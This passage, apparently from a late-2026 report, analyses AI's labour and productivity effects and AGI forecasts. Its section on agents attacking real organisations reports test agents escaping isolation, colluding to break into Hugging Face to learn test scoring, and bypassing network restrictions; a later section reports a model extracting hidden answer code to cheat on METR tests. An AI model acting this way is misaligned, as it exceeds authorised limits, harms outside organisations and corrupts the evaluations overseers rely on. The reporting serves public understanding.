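They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure is the ratio of the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Roughly half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs.

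Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, so whatever reduced young people's employment did not affect everyone in those occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and didn't appear where they mainly use it as an assistant. Base pay changed little.

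Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which other differences between occupations the researchers adjust for. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

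| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| none | −18 percentage points |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| remote work | −15 |
| share of graduates | −9 |
| all three together | −8, not distinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education changes the estimated effect of AI more than any other adjustment, and it is hard to know whether to do it. If AI is good at replacing knowledge learned from books, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates have struggled in recent years for other reasons, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, leaving education out overstates AI's effect.

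Young people's employment in exposed occupations was also unusual before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

Payroll data may also overstate the national gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points at ADP's firms but 2 points in a large Census survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused.

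### The case for blaming remote work

Jobs that people can do with a chatbot can mostly be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between how occupations rank by exposure to AI and by remote work. A study that looks only at AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

Remote work could plausibly lead firms to hire experienced workers over beginners, because new employees who work from home are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues.

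Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they tested AI and remote work separately, two standard deviations more exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of an occupation's new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, remote work still predicted the decline, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

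The timing gives their argument some support. Harvard economist David Deming writes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a New York Fed analysis that also attributes higher unemployment among young graduates to remote work. But remote work doesn't fit the timing perfectly either, since offices emptied in 2020 and the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026.

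Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could on ADP's data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They also found the divergence in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls at mostly large American firms, while Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job advertisements in four countries.

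Other evidence makes it less likely that AI is the only cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

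AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, such as customer service and programming, but nobody has measured how much of the 19% is due to it. Records of which firms adopted AI, when, and whom they then stopped hiring would help, as long as researchers could separate AI's effect from other differences between early adopters and other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot make this comparison themselves because ADP's records are anonymous.

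### More code, slightly more software

AI's effect on output is easiest to see in programming. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 802 of the company's developers by Hao He and colleagues, found that the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

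AI accounted for only part of this increase. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though those methods tend to understate an effect that grows with practice. The company placed no limits on AI use, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

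The company's number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review replaced the missing human reviews. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but a hidden security flaw might not show up for years.

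AI raised output by 44% in software projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This is a bad sign for banks and defence ministries, which depend on a lot of old software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates for developers using the full range of AI tools, including agents that work alone, shrink at almost every stage:

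| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| lines of code | 17.3 times |
| saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| pull requests | 2.5 times |
| projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| published releases | 1.3 times |

The bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's theory of weak links would produce this pattern. A release needs code, but also someone to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility if it fails. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the other work. If writing code made up half of a product's cost, Jones and Tonetti's formula with that elasticity would give only 26% more output even if code became free and unlimited.

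More new apps are appearing in most large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might stay flat even if quality improved. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, where some of the benefit may be.

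### National productivity

An effect on the whole economy is much harder to detect, and people can cite productivity figures for or against an AI boom depending on the period they choose. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. But over the year to that quarter, it grew by only 1.9%, a little below the average since 1947.

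Even a real effect on productivity might be too small to detect. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and Deming estimated in early 2025, from workers' own reports of time saved, that generative AI could have raised American productivity by 1.1%. Spread over the two years since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons, and the gain Acemoglu forecast, less than 0.07% a year, would be undetectable.

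AI also affects economic statistics in ways that have little to do with how well it works. Spending on data centres raises output while companies are building them, but a firm whose best people spend a year reorganising it around AI will look less productive until the reorganisation brings results. Computers also took a long time to show up in the figures. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

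### Agents that attacked real organisations

The clearest new risk to public security in 2026 came from AI companies' own tests. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. This is evidence that many agents can cooperate on something their developer never authorised, but not that these agents were trying to gain power or harm anyone.

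Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents went back to April. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Two competing laboratories had made similar mistakes, which suggests a weakness in how the industry runs such tests.

In response to the incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and some riskier training for several weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. After another agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,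 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

These cases can't show how often ordinary customers' agents attack anyone, because the companies were testing hacking at the time. Outsiders also depend largely on the laboratories and their victims to disclose such incidents. But the cases make it look realistic to assume, as RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did, that nobody would know at first who was behind an attack by AI agents. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding, even though the developer was cooperative and had records to search.

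### Criminals and governments

People have also used AI to carry out attacks, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies whose models they used. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and said that a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included false findings, which slowed the attackers down.

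Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions, so it had better information than almost anyone else. But it also sells AI for cyber defence, and it published too little technical detail for outsiders to check the 80% to 90% estimate. The reports are good evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how common they are, especially since nobody monitors what attackers do with open-weight models on their own computers.

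The use of AI in fraud is better established. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The total cost of fraud using AI is uncertain because police forces mostly count crimes by type rather than by the software involved.

There is less sign of successful political manipulation. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that five covert influence campaigns had used its models and had gained no significant audience as a result. AI did out-persuade champion debaters in trials, but a propagandist has to get voters' attention first. There is also no publicly confirmed case of a biological attack that AI made possible, but this is a poor reason for confidence because such attacks are very rare anyway.

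### Whether slow effects count against AGI

The modest effects so far are strong evidence against claims that current models have already transformed the economy. Whether they are also evidence against predictions about AGI depends on why larger effects have been delayed.

If firms hold back because agents make too many mistakes, the evidence has little bearing on AGI, which by most definitions would make no more mistakes than a competent employee. But AGI would face some of the same obstacles if the delay comes from old software, missing data or customers with no time for another app. The evidence includes both kinds of delay. Reviewers were a bottleneck at He and colleagues' company partly because someone had to check the AI's work. A more reliable model would need less checking, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to use new apps.

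Successive generations of programming tools offer a rough test of whether better AI leads to more finished software. Demirer and colleagues found that the first tools, which only completed lines of code, raised commits by about 36% and releases by 10%. With agents added, the gains were 180% and 30%. The bottlenecks are therefore not fixed, since releases rose with better AI, but the gain in releases grew threefold while the gain in commits grew fivefold. If this pattern continues, an AGI would have large effects, but much smaller ones than its abilities alone would suggest. A system that could also choose what to build, test it and find customers might break the pattern, and the first sign would probably be a jump in releases and sales rather than in lines of code.

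Slow adoption has even less bearing on when AGI will arrive. A laboratory can keep improving its models while most firms ignore them, as long as investors or a few large customers keep paying. If revenue fell short of investors' expectations for several years, funding for larger data centres could run out, and slow adoption would then delay AGI as well as its effects.

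## Forecasts of AGI and the record of earlier forecasts

Published forecasts for the arrival of AGI range from 2027 to the next century. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some estimate how much AI is already speeding up its own development, and others survey many experts. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and about what would count as AGI.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

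The best-known trend is in time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, which also ran the trials with experienced programmers, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries every task six times. Agents nearly always manage the shortest tasks and usually fail the longest, so METR fits a logistic curve that falls smoothly between the two:

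chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.85, and the curve implies 95% success on half-hour tasks, 99% on tasks of about four minutes, and 12% on month-long tasks. The estimates at the extremes are rough because METR has too few tasks there to check them.

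Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph doesn't address reliability, which matters in any job where failure is expensive. But the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so later models have tended to succeed much more often at tasks that earlier models completed half the time.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person. The agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its odds of success also vary between tasks near the horizon, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people about two hours, roughly GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

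### From a day's work to a month's

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches some target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. From 16 hours, that is 3.4 doublings away.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
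| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the dates range from about July 2027 to September 2029. The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method and covered models released since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If the 89-day doubling time continued, models would reach month-long tasks in ten months.

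The choice of doubling time therefore matters more than the exact starting horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by about five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. However, the data couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also distort the trend.

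An AI that could do a month-long software task would not necessarily be an AGI. The calculation gives a date only for software tasks, so a forecaster still has to judge what that implies about other kinds of work.

### Few long tasks, and some cheating

METR's January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Revising the set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed.

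A test with few hard tasks can show that a model is very good but not how good. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By the time METR tested Mythos Preview, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

The next leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even harder to measure because it cheated. In June, METR (2026) found that Sol exploited the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated such attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year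 and a half of progress. METR didn't consider any of the figures a reliable measure of Sol's abilities.

METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can mark the result. The people the AI is compared with have no more background than it does, and an employee who knew the project might finish far sooner. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample was small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

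METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and reports similar exponential growth. The lengths of the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The time-horizon graph is decent evidence that AI is improving quickly at many things, but it is poor evidence of how long a job AI can do in a particular office.

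On 20 November, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), including much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but this kind of training is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction.

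### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that AI will take over AI research and that each generation of AI will then produce the next one faster. By late 2026 there was some direct evidence about this, nearly all of it from inside two companies.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures are not independent. METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October examining internal data for its own assessment. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index. Its models gained about 15 points a year on that index until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The newer rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a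 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Several forecasters brought their dates forward because of this guess.

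The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. That is a fair safety argument, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially.

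Even the 1.9 is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

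OpenAI measured something closer to ordinary work. It estimated how often its agents completed research tasks by themselves:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), are much lower than METR's benchmark would suggest. Success rates across tasks ranged from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes.

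Naam estimates that agents could handle research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

This seems to conflict with the fast progress in the table. Agents in October did better on tasks of four to eight hours than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so at modest success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Agents may have got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two points for each month gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable,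 but the result is close to Naam's.

His starting point changes the forecast considerably. Getting from 16 minutes to a month of work requires 9.3 doublings, which would take 37 months at one doubling every four months, or 65 months at one every seven. Counting from October 2026, that means late 2029 or early 2032, and later still if he is right that reliability is improving slowly.

In July, another METR experiment compared the cost-effectiveness of agents and people. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. People's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agent increased the speed by about 1.5%, and that agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.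 The project's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies, but outsiders can't determine precisely by how much. In tests by METR and OpenAI, it has not yet been good at deciding what is worth doing. If that ability improved as quickly as programming has, forecasts that AGI will arrive soon would look much stronger.

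### Asking the experts

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be similar. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through, or that they pictured something quite different when they read "occupation".

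People tend to give later dates when a survey asks how likely AGI is by a certain year than when it asks in which year AGI becomes 50% likely. AI Impacts asked both ways and averaged the results. In its next survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved earlier, to 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The panel thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave 2050 as the date if it does. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), with the chance reaching 50% some years later. The panel's "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave 2047, also assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

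Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and their forecast dates differ. The easier question requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system that can, among other things, pass a tougher two-hour conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions, but neither question requires the system to hold a job.

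The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

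| Source | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, easier question | a system that passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, harder question | a stricter set, including a physical task | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
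| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | machines that can do every occupation | 2116 |

The order of the table mostly follows how demanding each question's definition is. But definitions don't explain all the differences, since the AI Futures forecasters think white-collar work could be automated within months of the first milestone, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects something similar decades later. The forecasters also differ, since someone who believes AGI is close is more likely to make a career of forecasting it, while a conference author may spend only a few minutes on the question.

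In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of the 475 respondents, who were mostly academics, thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result shows that confidence in AGI was then much weaker outside the companies than inside them. It is weak evidence about current methods, because laboratories have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and agents, and it isn't clear whether the respondents would have counted these as scaling or as something new.

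### Forecasts that changed several times in a year

The AI Futures forecasters publish their revisions, so readers can see why their forecasts change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because METR's trend was faster, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that lower requirement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

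In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the uncertainty about the required horizon one of the method's "huge weaknesses" and wondered whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Then METR published its report on Anthropic, and Lifland moved his central date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

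A single report with most of its evidence redacted moved Lifland's date by three years. Forecasters ought to change their minds when they get new information, but a shift that large shows how little evidence supported the earlier date. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also expected less, predicting that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

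The group's most famous forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. When the forecasters checked its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. But in their November update they wrote that, if METR's estimates are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

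These verdicts concern different quantities, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Many agents working on short tasks under supervision might speed up a laboratory long before any of them could run a month-long project. Such a speedup wouldn't be enough to show that *AI 2027* was right, though, because the later part of its scenario depends on AI that works without people.

### Too early about AGI, too late about tests

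Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Two years later, Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions. More than a third placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs.

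Forecasts of specific test results, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute warned in 2026 that its newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

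The early and recent forecasters made different errors, which don't cancel out. The early optimists wrongly assumed that a machine that could prove theorems would soon be able to do everything else. Recent forecasters have underestimated how quickly companies could improve a test score by spending heavily. Both errors are compatible with a future in which AI passes every test people can write down but takes much longer to do all of their work. Simon's failed forecast isn't evidence that AGI is far off now, because he had no trend to extrapolate and his computers were vastly weaker.

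### The last predicted revolution in warfare

In the 1990s, after the Gulf War, many American strategists made a comparable prediction. They expected a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, computer networks and precision weapons would transform war. Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that American commanders would soon be able to see nearly everything of military importance in an area 200 miles on each side.

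Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more sceptical. In a book published in 2000, he examined 29 kinds of military technology and expected revolutionary progress by 2020 in only two, computer hardware and software. He expected much slower change in most of the rest, such as engines, armour and ships. He reviewed the forecast in 2018 and judged it largely correct.

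The wars of those years support him. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, as the enthusiasts might have hoped, and then spent years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians. Even with better sensors, troops couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Computers had improved as fast as anyone predicted, but armies still needed vehicles, fuel and people who spoke the local language.

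Some of the revolution arrived later, in a different form. Cheap drones and commercial satellites have made it very hard to move unseen near the front in Ukraine. Owens predicted the technology more accurately than he predicted who would benefit from it. He expected this kind of visibility to give the United States an advantage over everyone else, but in Ukraine both sides have it and the front has moved slowly.

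O'Hanlon's approach of going through technologies one at a time is a useful check on claims about AGI, but he treated computing as one entry on a list of 29, and an AGI might speed up work on many of the others. He did expect faster change between 2020 and 2040 than in the previous two decades, partly because of robotics and AI.

### Predicting effects instead of dates

A government can't predict the effects of AGI from its arrival date alone, and far fewer people have forecast those effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has made some social predictions. In late 2025, its median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. That would be a large change in how people work, but "assist" covers everything from drafting an email to writing most of a program.

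In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, unlike a forecast about a mathematics test.

In a later study, the same institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but the test's makers found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

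The experts therefore expected AI to pass the test years later than it did. They may also have overestimated what passing it would mean. In the 2025 laboratory trial, o3 and similar models gave beginners no clear benefit, though an experienced biologist might gain more. Still, the case shows why a forecast of harm needs to cover both what AI will be able to do and what people will manage to do with it.

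No panel of similar size seems to have published probabilities for AGI's military effects, such as whether it would let one nuclear power disarm another or how long the leader in AGI would keep its advantage. Strategists have argued about both, mostly without giving numbers. Long-range forecasts would be hard to score, but forecasters could start with smaller questions whose answers could be checked against armies' own records within a few years, such as what share of drone strikes will use automatic guidance in 2028, or whether the time from finding a target to attacking it will halve.
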